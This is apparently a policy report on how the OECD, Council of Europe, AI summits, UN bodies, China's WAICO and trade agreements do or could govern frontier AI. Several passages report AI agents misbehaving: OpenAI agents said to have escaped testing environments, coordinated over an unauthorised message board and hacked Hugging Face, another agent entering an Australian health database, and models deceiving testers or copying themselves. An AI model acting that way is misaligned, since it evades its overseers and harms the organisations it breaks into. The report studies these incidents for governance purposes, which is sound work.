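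1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages those risks and secures its systems
3. what it publishes about its models
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it labels AI-generated content
6. what safety research it pays for
7. what it does for wider human interests

An organisation might explain how it ranks risks, whether outsiders test its systems and how it guards model weights. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying or grading them.

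Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as NTT, NEC and other Japanese companies that few people would count as frontier developers. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not report and faced no consequences.

OECD staff analysed these reports later that year. They found that large technology companies generally had more developed practices than the other organisations, and that tools for marking AI-generated content were uncommon outside that group. The analysis is a useful description of these practices, but it doesn't show that the code changed them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety policies and reports on their models before the framework opened, so their answers may describe what they would have done anyway. A better test would compare how practices changed at companies that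 reported and those that didn't. Even simpler comparisons are hard, because organisations answer the questionnaire in their own words and nobody checks the answers.

### The treaty's compromise on private companies

Governments at the Council of Europe set out to write binding law, and one of their most contentious arguments was over whether it should cover private companies.

An expert committee began the preparatory work in 2019. Its feasibility study raised the option of a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states considerable room in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention sets more concrete duties. Stoyanova lists the advantages given in the study: detailed obligations might be premature, more states would accept a looser text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

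The June 2022 and February 2023 drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention were fairly strict about companies. They covered AI activities by "public or private actors" and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision. In the July 2023 draft, negotiators removed the direct regulation of companies and nearly all of the specific rights.

Hoxtell's interviews help explain why. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules on public bodies and companies acting for them, but not on the private sector in general. Congress had not yet decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. The Americans therefore wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover other companies only if a government chose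 to include them.

The Commission wanted an opt-out, so that the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. That would have set a stronger baseline and matched the AI Act, but it might have driven away the United States and the United Kingdom. European officials could compromise because the Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained. Many EU governments also cared more about attracting a wide range of signatories than about an ambitious text.

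The final version is a compromise. Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other companies "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

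A party therefore can't ignore private companies altogether, as the American opt-in would have allowed. But the treaty has nothing like the 20-year patent term in TRIPS, which a panel can check against a country's law. A government that picks "other appropriate measures" could plausibly point to laws it already has.

The treaty has further exemptions that matter at least as much for frontier AI. According to the Council of Europe's summary, it does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier developers train and test models for months before release, and some of the dangers that most concern governments could arise in that period. Campaign groups wanted the obligations to cover early research,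 but officials resisted, arguing that prescriptive rules would stifle innovation. Whether the treaty covers a dangerous unreleased model will depend on how the parties interpret the exception for testing.

Companies seem to have done little in the negotiations themselves to bring this about. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but according to Hoxtell, company representatives realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them, and they mostly held back. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Governments kept both companies and campaign groups out of the drafting group, partly because negotiating positions had been leaking.

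The drug, film and computer companies behind TRIPS were far more active than the AI companies, and published an outline of the agreement they wanted. AI companies may still have had influence. The American position suited them, and they may have helped to shape it in Washington, which wouldn't have required a seat at the talks in Strasbourg. Stoyanova found that the preparatory papers, including the positions of individual states, remain closed to the public, so the official record can't show whether AI companies influenced it.

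The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no one else had done so by late October. Its ratification does not count towards the three ratifications that must come from the Council of Europe's member states, and none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Those three will therefore most likely come from the 15 other European states that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino. Because the treaty takes effect only after a waiting period of at least three months, it cannot be in force before early 2027.

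Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, negotiations between ministries and new domestic rules, all of which take longer than signing. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations of what the treaty requires. According to eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, each party must also report on its activities within two years and periodically after that, and maintain oversight bodies that are independent of those they oversee.

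The treaty would do little about frontier AI just by entering into force. If Norway, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino ratified it tomorrow, it would have the five ratifications it needs, but the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, would still not be parties.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was mainly about the dangers of frontier models. Later hosts widened the agenda, and the declarations changed with it.

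| Summit | Governments behind the text | Major AI powers that did not sign | Typical words on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | "severe risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
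| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | None | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

At Bletchley, governments declared that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the declaration balanced these warnings with praise for AI's "enormous global opportunities". The amount of space given to each theme changed later.

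The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers named two kinds of severe risk: models that give real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to set shared thresholds for such risks by the next summit, in France. China attended the Seoul summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

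The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The French government had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement focused on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with much more on access, jobs and energy use than on safety. The signatories, who included China and India, commended the two earlier summits on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security.

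The hosts of the New Delhi summit focused on what AI could do for development. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration, which contains no binding duties for developers. The head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the American endorsement didn't signal a change of position.

Wider participation probably explains much of the decline. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 does not explain all of it, because France had chosen its broader agenda in 2024, before the American election. The new administration then refused to sign even the weaker text that resulted. Abecassis (2024), in *Global Governance of Digital Economy*, argues that a single regime for AI is hard to design because AI is at once an economic competition, a geopolitical confrontation and an ethical debate. Twenty-eight governments could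 agree to discuss one part of that, the danger of the most capable models. Governments with no frontier developers had more reason to ask about access to the technology, and a text that more than 80 governments could sign was likely to be general. The treaty's negotiators had also given up detail to attract more signatories.

### What these forums do well and badly

The best argument for working in small, non-binding forums is speed. The G7 took about five months from announcing a process to publishing a code. The OECD updated its definition within a year of ChatGPT's release. The Council of Europe began its work in 2019 and still has no treaty in force. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Council of Europe, because seven governments can agree quickly on a text that binds none of them. Still, model capabilities can change a great deal in seven years, so it is a real advantage that a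 code, unlike a treaty, can be rewritten in months.

These forums can also draw on technical knowledge that most foreign ministries lack. The governments at Bletchley backed an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The OECD's revised definition addressed a problem in the old one. The Council of Europe also had experts available. By its own count, 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other groups took part, but they could only comment on drafts that governments had written without them.

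Shared vocabulary is the benefit with the clearest evidence, because the OECD's wording now appears in statutes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that consistent rules make trade easier and leave companies less room to shop around for a lenient regulator. It describes companies that no longer know which of the many principles, standards and frameworks to follow, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI-related standards. Common terms help with this confusion, but they don't remove the incentive to shop around, because two governments can define AI identically and still impose very different duties on its developers.

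Narrow membership is the most common complaint. Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only the seven G7 members belonged to all. Hoxtell questions the legitimacy of the Council of Europe's treaty because of China's absence and the fairly narrow range of like-minded states that wrote it.

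The exclusion of those 118 countries is mainly a fairness problem, because they do very little frontier development. China's absence from the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves a gap in coverage, because its government oversees some of the world's leading developers. Among these forums, China has discussed frontier risks alongside the United States only at the summits, and it did not sign the summit text that covered those risks in most detail.

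The lack of any sanction has had visible effects. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on thresholds but had no work to show in Paris, and no government lost anything as a result. Developers also have reasons to ignore the OECD's questionnaire, because answering it takes work and gives their critics more to examine, and honest answers may reveal weaknesses.

Soft law can still become binding later, as much of the content of the Seoul pledges did in California and the OECD's definition did in the EU. The definition is a weaker precedent for safety rules because it imposes no obligations. The EU's legislators had to decide for themselves what makers of general-purpose models must do and how large the fines should be. They set the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

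## What can the United Nations decide about frontier AI, and what is China's new organisation for?

The United Nations can study frontier AI, host talks and recommend rules. Only its Security Council can give orders to all 193 member states, and the United States and China can each veto those orders. WAICO, the organisation China proposed in 2025, has far fewer members, and its founders mainly want to spread access to AI and align technical standards. Neither organisation has yet made a safety rule that a frontier developer must follow.

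### What UN bodies can and cannot do

Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and can set up new bodies, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations that governments are not legally required to follow. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution drafted by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July 2024 it adopted one drafted by China on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Both passed without a vote and had well over 100 co-sponsors.

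The Assembly can also launch treaty negotiations, as it did on cybercrime, but an AI treaty looks distant. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The ITU is the UN's agency for telecommunications and technical standards.

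The Security Council has 15 members and can issue binding orders to every state on matters of peace and security. An order needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The Council mostly deals with particular conflicts, but it has occasionally made general rules. In 2004, for example, its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

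In principle, the Security Council could require every state to make frontier developers guard their model weights in the same way. Such a rule would bind countries that had never agreed to it, including any that hoped to attract developers with laxer laws. But it could pass only if both leading AI powers supported it or abstained.

The ITU's technical standards get much less attention than the Council. In March 2025 the agency adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, and the standard's backers are now turning it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, leads this work. ITU standards are voluntary, but a government can write one into its laws or purchasing rules, and a company may then have to pass the test to sell its model there. The test's designers therefore have some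 say over what counts as a safe model, even without a treaty.

### The scientific panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through Resolution 79/325. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The UN Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. Their main task is to write an annual report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The resolution requires this report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that outside testers regularly get past the safeguards developers use to stop models from helping with biological weapons, but it couldn't tell governments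 to require better safeguards. It also has no power to inspect a model or demand a company's records.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus. Its diplomats now argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members.

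The panel issued its first findings days before the Geneva dialogue. Stokel-Walker takes them as a warning that if governments wait for proof of serious harm before regulating AI, the proof may arrive too late to prevent that harm. This is an argument for acting early, but it doesn't settle which safeguards to require or how strict they should be.

In September the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account appeared about two months after the attack, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That is fast for a UN body, but the panel has to rely on what developers and outside investigators choose to disclose.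 It might have had nothing to describe if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The United Nations had invited written submissions from governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society. The proposed themes included AI's social and economic effects, gaps between countries in access and skills, and safe and trustworthy AI.

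The governments' statements differed on basic matters. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan or Türkiye, so the divide was not simply between democracies and other states. The three scholars also found that the statements contained very little about which forum should stop AI development from threatening peace or security.

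Access to AI was the most common theme. Komaitis (2026) reports in *The Internet Had a North Star* that many developing countries argued that governance could not be separated from computing power, infrastructure, skilled people and economic opportunity. He writes that for much of the world the urgent danger is exclusion from the next technological revolution, and the risks of frontier models seem theoretical by comparison. The three scholars think access is the subject on which the UN could most plausibly produce commitments.

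Another participant, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video and technology, said that some major frontier developers had stayed away and that there was too little discussion of rights and guardrails. Komaitis objected that governments made the decisions themselves and only consulted companies, engineers and campaigners, although private laboratories build the frontier models. He also found that delegates spent little time on the subjects most likely to divide them, including military uses, mass surveillance and the market power of large companies.

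The United States and China both sent representatives, but neither was very willing to make collective commitments. Komaitis thinks they see AI governance mainly as part of their strategic competition and want to keep their options open. He is a critic of the process and does not say which proposals they resisted. Still, China's reticence in Geneva is hard to reconcile with its public support for a strong UN role.

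The outcome was an 18-page summary, which the two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. Governments did not negotiate or adopt its text, so the points of agreement it records do not bind anyone. One recurring theme was protecting children, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its Co-Chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering and standards association, told the Geneva summit that a treaty before then would be "difficult".

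The UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission that week. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its mandate is to widen access to AI and build trust, but it cannot make rules. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is represented on it, and Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it has no members from civil society or universities.

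### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

The Security Council met on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, during France's presidency. The Council had discussed AI before, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had briefed it in 2023. But according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the 2026 meeting was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the members on the dangers.

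France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it was giving more people access to expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry. This argument matters legally as well as politically, because the Council can issue orders only if it first finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it has already treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as such a threat. A model that deceives its developers would be harder to classify this way, unless it had also carried out an attack.

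Attacks had already happened by the time the Council met. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position.

Members adopt nothing at a briefing, so the Council created no obligations for governments or developers. Within days, the United States and China had agreed on their own channel for AI incidents. Both had been preparing for a summit between their presidents, so the briefing probably did little to bring about the agreement. The agreement is better evidence that two governments with vetoes did not need the Council to deal with each other.

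### The American objection and the answer to it

Kratsios had made a fuller case to the Council a year earlier, when he rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In the American view, a central authority would be slow and bureaucratic and would hold back a technology that could make people richer and healthier. The United States wants decisions to stay with sovereign nations, which answer to their own citizens and can cooperate when it suits them. When the Assembly voted on the panel, American diplomats added that authoritarian governments could gain influence over an international body and use it to promote surveillance and control.

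The same administration does accept some international cooperation, since it endorsed the New Delhi declaration and made the incident deal with China. Its worry about influence also has some basis. Chinese state-backed experts lead the ITU's work on testing models, so American officials who distrust the Chinese government have some reason not to want those tests to become a world standard.

The case against the UN's current work is weaker. The panel is not allowed to recommend policy, and the Dialogue ends in a summary that nobody has to accept. Neither can license a developer or delay a model. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests that he is more worried about what these bodies could become, and non-binding commitments do sometimes become binding law, as the Seoul pledges did in California. But to turn the panel into a regulator of American companies, the UN would need either a treaty, which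 the United States could decline to ratify, or a Security Council order, which it could veto.

The 118 countries that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024 make a different argument. They have no place in the talks between Washington and Beijing either, and the UN is where they can speak on formally equal terms. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

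Their answer also draws on sovereignty. If an American developer's agent breaks into a foreign government's database, as happened to Australia, that country's citizens cannot vote out the officials who decided how closely to supervise the developer. Australia is a close US ally and can complain to Washington directly, but Lesotho or Zambia would have much less influence.

A seat at the UN does not guarantee poorer countries influence. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked in Geneva how the UN could offer them more than a "performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

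The two sides are partly arguing about different things, and both have a good point, the Americans about speed and the excluded states about who bears the risks. A more powerful UN might not produce strict safety rules, though. If the majority in Geneva could have decided, it would probably have started with cheaper access to computing power and models. That may well be the right priority for those countries, but it would not require anyone to test a frontier model.

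### How WAICO came about

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai. He also presented a 13-point plan for global AI governance, whose principles include respect for sovereignty, development, open cooperation, and safety and controllability. China had set out many of the same ideas in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese officials present WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital and AI capacity, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

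Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the motoring and technology site Supercar Blondie, lists ten African countries, twelve Asian ones including China, four from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Several signatories, such as Laos and Pakistan, are close partners of China, but Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya also have strong ties to the West.

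Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. India was in neither group.

The agreement had 38 signatories by November. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. China was the first founding member to do so. A few days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational.

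Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia's decision. Either way, WAICO has no record of decisions to judge.

### What WAICO can do

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. When it signed, the Russian government listed WAICO's main functions as making technical standards more consistent, helping AI systems work together, and encouraging open-source development. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) adds the broader aims of widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical and trusted systems. According to Klerk.ru,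 WAICO will also help members coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI into industry and medicine.

WAICO could perform all of these functions without any power over developers. A joint training programme needs money and teachers, and members can agree on a common standard voluntarily. None of the functions would involve inspecting a model, investigating an incident or penalising a government for failing to regulate a company.

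Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts. Their draft, written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates from June 2026, before the signing. They read each body's statement of purpose and scored its emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated:

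orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that fully emphasised sovereignty, development, openness and safety but left out rights would score 3 − 1 = 2. Guey and colleagues also gave each body up to five points for having a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or text | Who can join | Orientation | Machinery in place (out of 5) |
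|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Seoul AI summit | Limited group | −0.5 | 2 |
| OECD principles | Entry depends on capability | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Entry depends on shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Entry depends on shared values | −1.5 | 4 |

Only WAICO and China's 2023 declaration combined openness to all countries with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Western-led bodies mostly admitted countries with shared values and focused on rights and safety. The UN is also open to all countries, but it pairs development with human rights.

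The comparison is a good guide to how WAICO's founders wanted to present it. It is less useful for frontier safety because the formula adds rights and safety together. A government could support strict tests for dangerous models but object to any mention of human rights, and those positions would partly cancel out in its score. Guey and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored WAICO from a founding announcement, which is likely to be broader than the negotiated legal texts behind some of the other scores. WAICO now has a signed agreement and known members, so it would probably get more than one point for machinery.

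### A rival forum or a development body?

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. President Xi Jinping's remarks give this description some support. The day after the signing, he warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, which The Business Times' *Waico* reads as a rebuke to American policy. He also criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories.

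China could also have helped poorer countries through the ITU, which already works on digital development, or through the group it leads at the UN on building AI capacity. A separate organisation headquartered in Shanghai gives China more influence over the agenda than it has at either, which is a reason to doubt that development is the organisation's only purpose.

China does not appear to have moved any frontier safety rule to WAICO. When developing countries took drug patents to other forums, they wanted to loosen binding obligations under TRIPS. No comparable international obligation exists for frontier AI, so WAICO's members have none to loosen. The WAICO agreement also treats the UN as the central platform, according to Klerk.ru, and China has continued to take part in UN talks.

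WAICO's members have also stayed in the Western-led forums. Indonesia and Kenya signed the 2024 Seoul statement, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's treaty. These governments seem to be joining whatever might be useful to them. If WAICO offers training and cheaper models, Kenya can accept them and still support the Seoul statement.

WAICO would also be a poor place to make a safety rule for all frontier AI companies. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, and it can already regulate them under its own law. A WAICO rule on testing would therefore change little at Chinese companies unless the Chinese government wanted it to. It would apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only where they sold to members that had adopted it.

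On present evidence, the development reading better describes what WAICO was set up to do. The rival reading is most plausible for technical standards. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the ITU's member states. If they agreed on a test for AI models in Shanghai, they could promote it together in Geneva and require it in their own markets. Companies elsewhere might then adopt the test to sell to WAICO members, whether or not their own governments approved of it. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, and this is one way that could happen.

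WAICO's first budget should be better evidence of its purpose than its founding statements, because training programmes and shared computing for dozens of countries would cost far more than a committee to write standards.

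## Do trade agreements stop governments inspecting AI models, and could they enforce safety standards?

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, but they still allow most of the inspections a frontier AI regulator would want. The bans don't cover test results, and they probably don't cover model weights. No trade agreement yet requires a developer to meet a safety standard. Governments could use trade to enforce one by refusing AI products from countries that don't supervise their developers, much as they once refused ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the Montreal Protocol. WTO law might well allow such a scheme if it were carefully designed. It would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

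### What the clauses protect

Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Companies usually keep it secret, and they worry that a government that demands it as a condition of entering its market will pass it to local rivals. Japan and Mongolia agreed the first source-code clause in 2015, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed a year later, also had one.

When the United States left the Pacific agreement, the other eleven countries suspended much of its intellectual property chapter but kept this clause. Keeping it was probably less of a burden, because longer patents raise the price of medicines, whereas few of those governments were demanding source code. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, points out that digital trade rules tend to commit governments to keep doing what they already do. That commitment becomes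 a burden if a government finds a new reason to inspect software after signing.

The newest of the four clauses compared below is in an agreement that the EU and India concluded in January 2026. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) describes its terms.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Algorithms | Which authorities are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
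| Pacific agreement (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Not mentioned | No general exemption for regulators; an exception for patent applications and disputes |
| US–Mexico–Canada agreement, Article 19.16 | Source code of any software, on the same condition | Covered if the source code expresses them | Any regulator or court, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
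| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code of any software, with no such condition | Not mentioned | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting public safety for users online |
| EU–India agreement, Article 9.9 | Source code of software, including software inside products, as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | No separate rule | Authorities carrying out investigations, inspections, examinations or enforcement; competition authorities; courts |

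The Pacific agreement's chapter on *Electronic Commerce* protects the least software but gives regulators the least discretion. Its source code clause covers only "mass-market" software, a term it doesn't define. A chatbot with millions of users would probably qualify, while a model adapted for a single bank would not. The clause also excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government may order a company to change its code to comply with the law, even though it has no general right to read that code.

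The North American clause covers more software but has a much wider exemption. The chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", which is broad enough to include procedures that aren't software. Under the exemption, any regulator can still demand the code or the algorithm for a specific inquiry if the regulator guards against leaks.

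The EU–UK agreement's title on Digital Trade is the only one of the four that doesn't tie the ban to market access, so it also covers demands made years after a product went on sale.

Kushe compares the EU–India clause with the one in India's recent agreement with the United Kingdom, which has two helpful footnotes. One clarifies that the protection doesn't cover an algorithm expressed in other forms, such as documentation. The other lists "algorithmic accountability" as a reason authorities may demand source code. The EU–India agreement has neither footnote, and Kushe argues that its exemptions let India inspect the code only after something has gone wrong. This may be too pessimistic, because an inspection doesn't have to follow an accident. But the text doesn't clearly authorise routine checks, and a cautious regulator might not risk them.

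Kushe also thinks the agreement is lopsided, since the EU can examine AI systems at home under its AI Act. But if the ban binds both sides, as such bans normally do, the EU can't use the Act to justify demanding code from an Indian company. The imbalance is commercial, because India is likely to buy far more advanced AI from Europe than it sells there.

Recent agreements have generally moved away from broad, categorical bans, according to ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (2025), a policy brief for South-East Asian governments negotiating their own digital agreement. Those governments have existing practices to protect, such as Indonesia's source-code requirements in public procurement and Malaysia's access to source code in criminal investigations.

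### A demand for weights before release

Suppose Canada passed a law requiring every frontier developer to give a regulator its model's weights and safety test results before releasing the model there. Canada has no such law. Because OpenAI is an American company, the North American agreement would protect its source code in Canada, but OpenAI would have to persuade the US government to bring a trade case because it could not bring one itself. No trade panel is known to have ruled on a source-code clause, so the outcome would depend on how a panel interpreted the clause.

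Canada can demand test results, such as a report on whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because they are neither source code nor algorithms expressed in source code.

It is harder to tell whether the clause covers model weights. The agreement doesn't define source code, so a panel would start from the term's ordinary meaning and consider the clause's context and purpose. Source code ordinarily means text that people write and other programmers can read. Training produces weights, and nobody can read them as instructions. They also sit in a separate file from the program that runs the model, so they aren't an algorithm "expressed in that source code".

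The American side could argue that the clause's purpose is to protect valuable secrets, so it would be strange to protect a fairly short program but not the weights, which cost far more to produce. That argument has some force, but negotiators could have written a clause protecting all trade secrets and instead named source code and algorithms. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) also finds that digital trade chapters don't mention weights. The more natural reading is therefore that Canada may demand the weights.

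The three governments could settle the question themselves. ICPA, a trade compliance association, lists a side letter on source code and model weights in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* as a possible result of the agreement's current review, but does not report that any government has proposed one.

Even if Canada won on weights, it might not get everything it needed, because weights do nothing without software to load and run them. If the regulator also asked for OpenAI's own software, it would be asking for source code and would need an exemption.

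The North American exemption applies to a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination. It would clearly apply if OpenAI reported that a model had deceived its testers and the regulator opened a case on that model. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a standing rule that every developer must hand over code for every model. Canada could argue that "inspection" and "examination" ordinarily include routine supervision, such as examining a bank that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. The United States could reply that this reading leaves almost nothing of the ban, because any government could make source code a condition of sale by calling the condition an examination.

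The American reply seems stronger against a blanket rule. Canada could more easily defend a law that let the regulator demand code one model at a time, with a reason for each demand. Even then, it could not rely on an exemption under the Pacific agreement, so it would have to argue that the software wasn't mass-market or turn to the general exceptions.

Those exceptions come from the WTO's services agreement. The exceptions chapter of the *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016) applies them to digital trade, and the North American agreement does much the same. The exceptions permit measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, or to enforce laws on matters such as safety, if the government isn't using those measures to discriminate arbitrarily or as disguised protection for its own industry.

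A panel would ask whether a milder check would protect Canadians equally well. The obvious candidate is testing through an API, which lets outsiders query a model while its weights and code stay on the developer's servers. Canada would then have to show what such testing misses. With the weights, testers can retrain a model to see how easily a thief could remove its safeguards, and they can study its internal workings for signs of behaviour that it doesn't show in conversation. Those are decent reasons for access to the weights, but weaker reasons for access to all the code that OpenAI used in training.

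The security exception would help Canada more. The Pacific text lets a government apply any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, so the government largely decides for itself whether a measure qualifies. The North American text is almost identical. The EU–UK exception is narrower, covering only listed situations such as arms traffic and emergencies in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel examining similar wording held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A government may also hesitate to call an ally's chatbot a security threat, since the ally could say the same about that government's exports.

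There is also a safety argument for the clause. Each government that holds a copy of a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft, which weight-security rules exist to prevent. Regulators can reduce this risk by examining the weights on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. That would also make a trade complaint harder to win, because the developer would keep control of its secrets.

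### The EU's access powers

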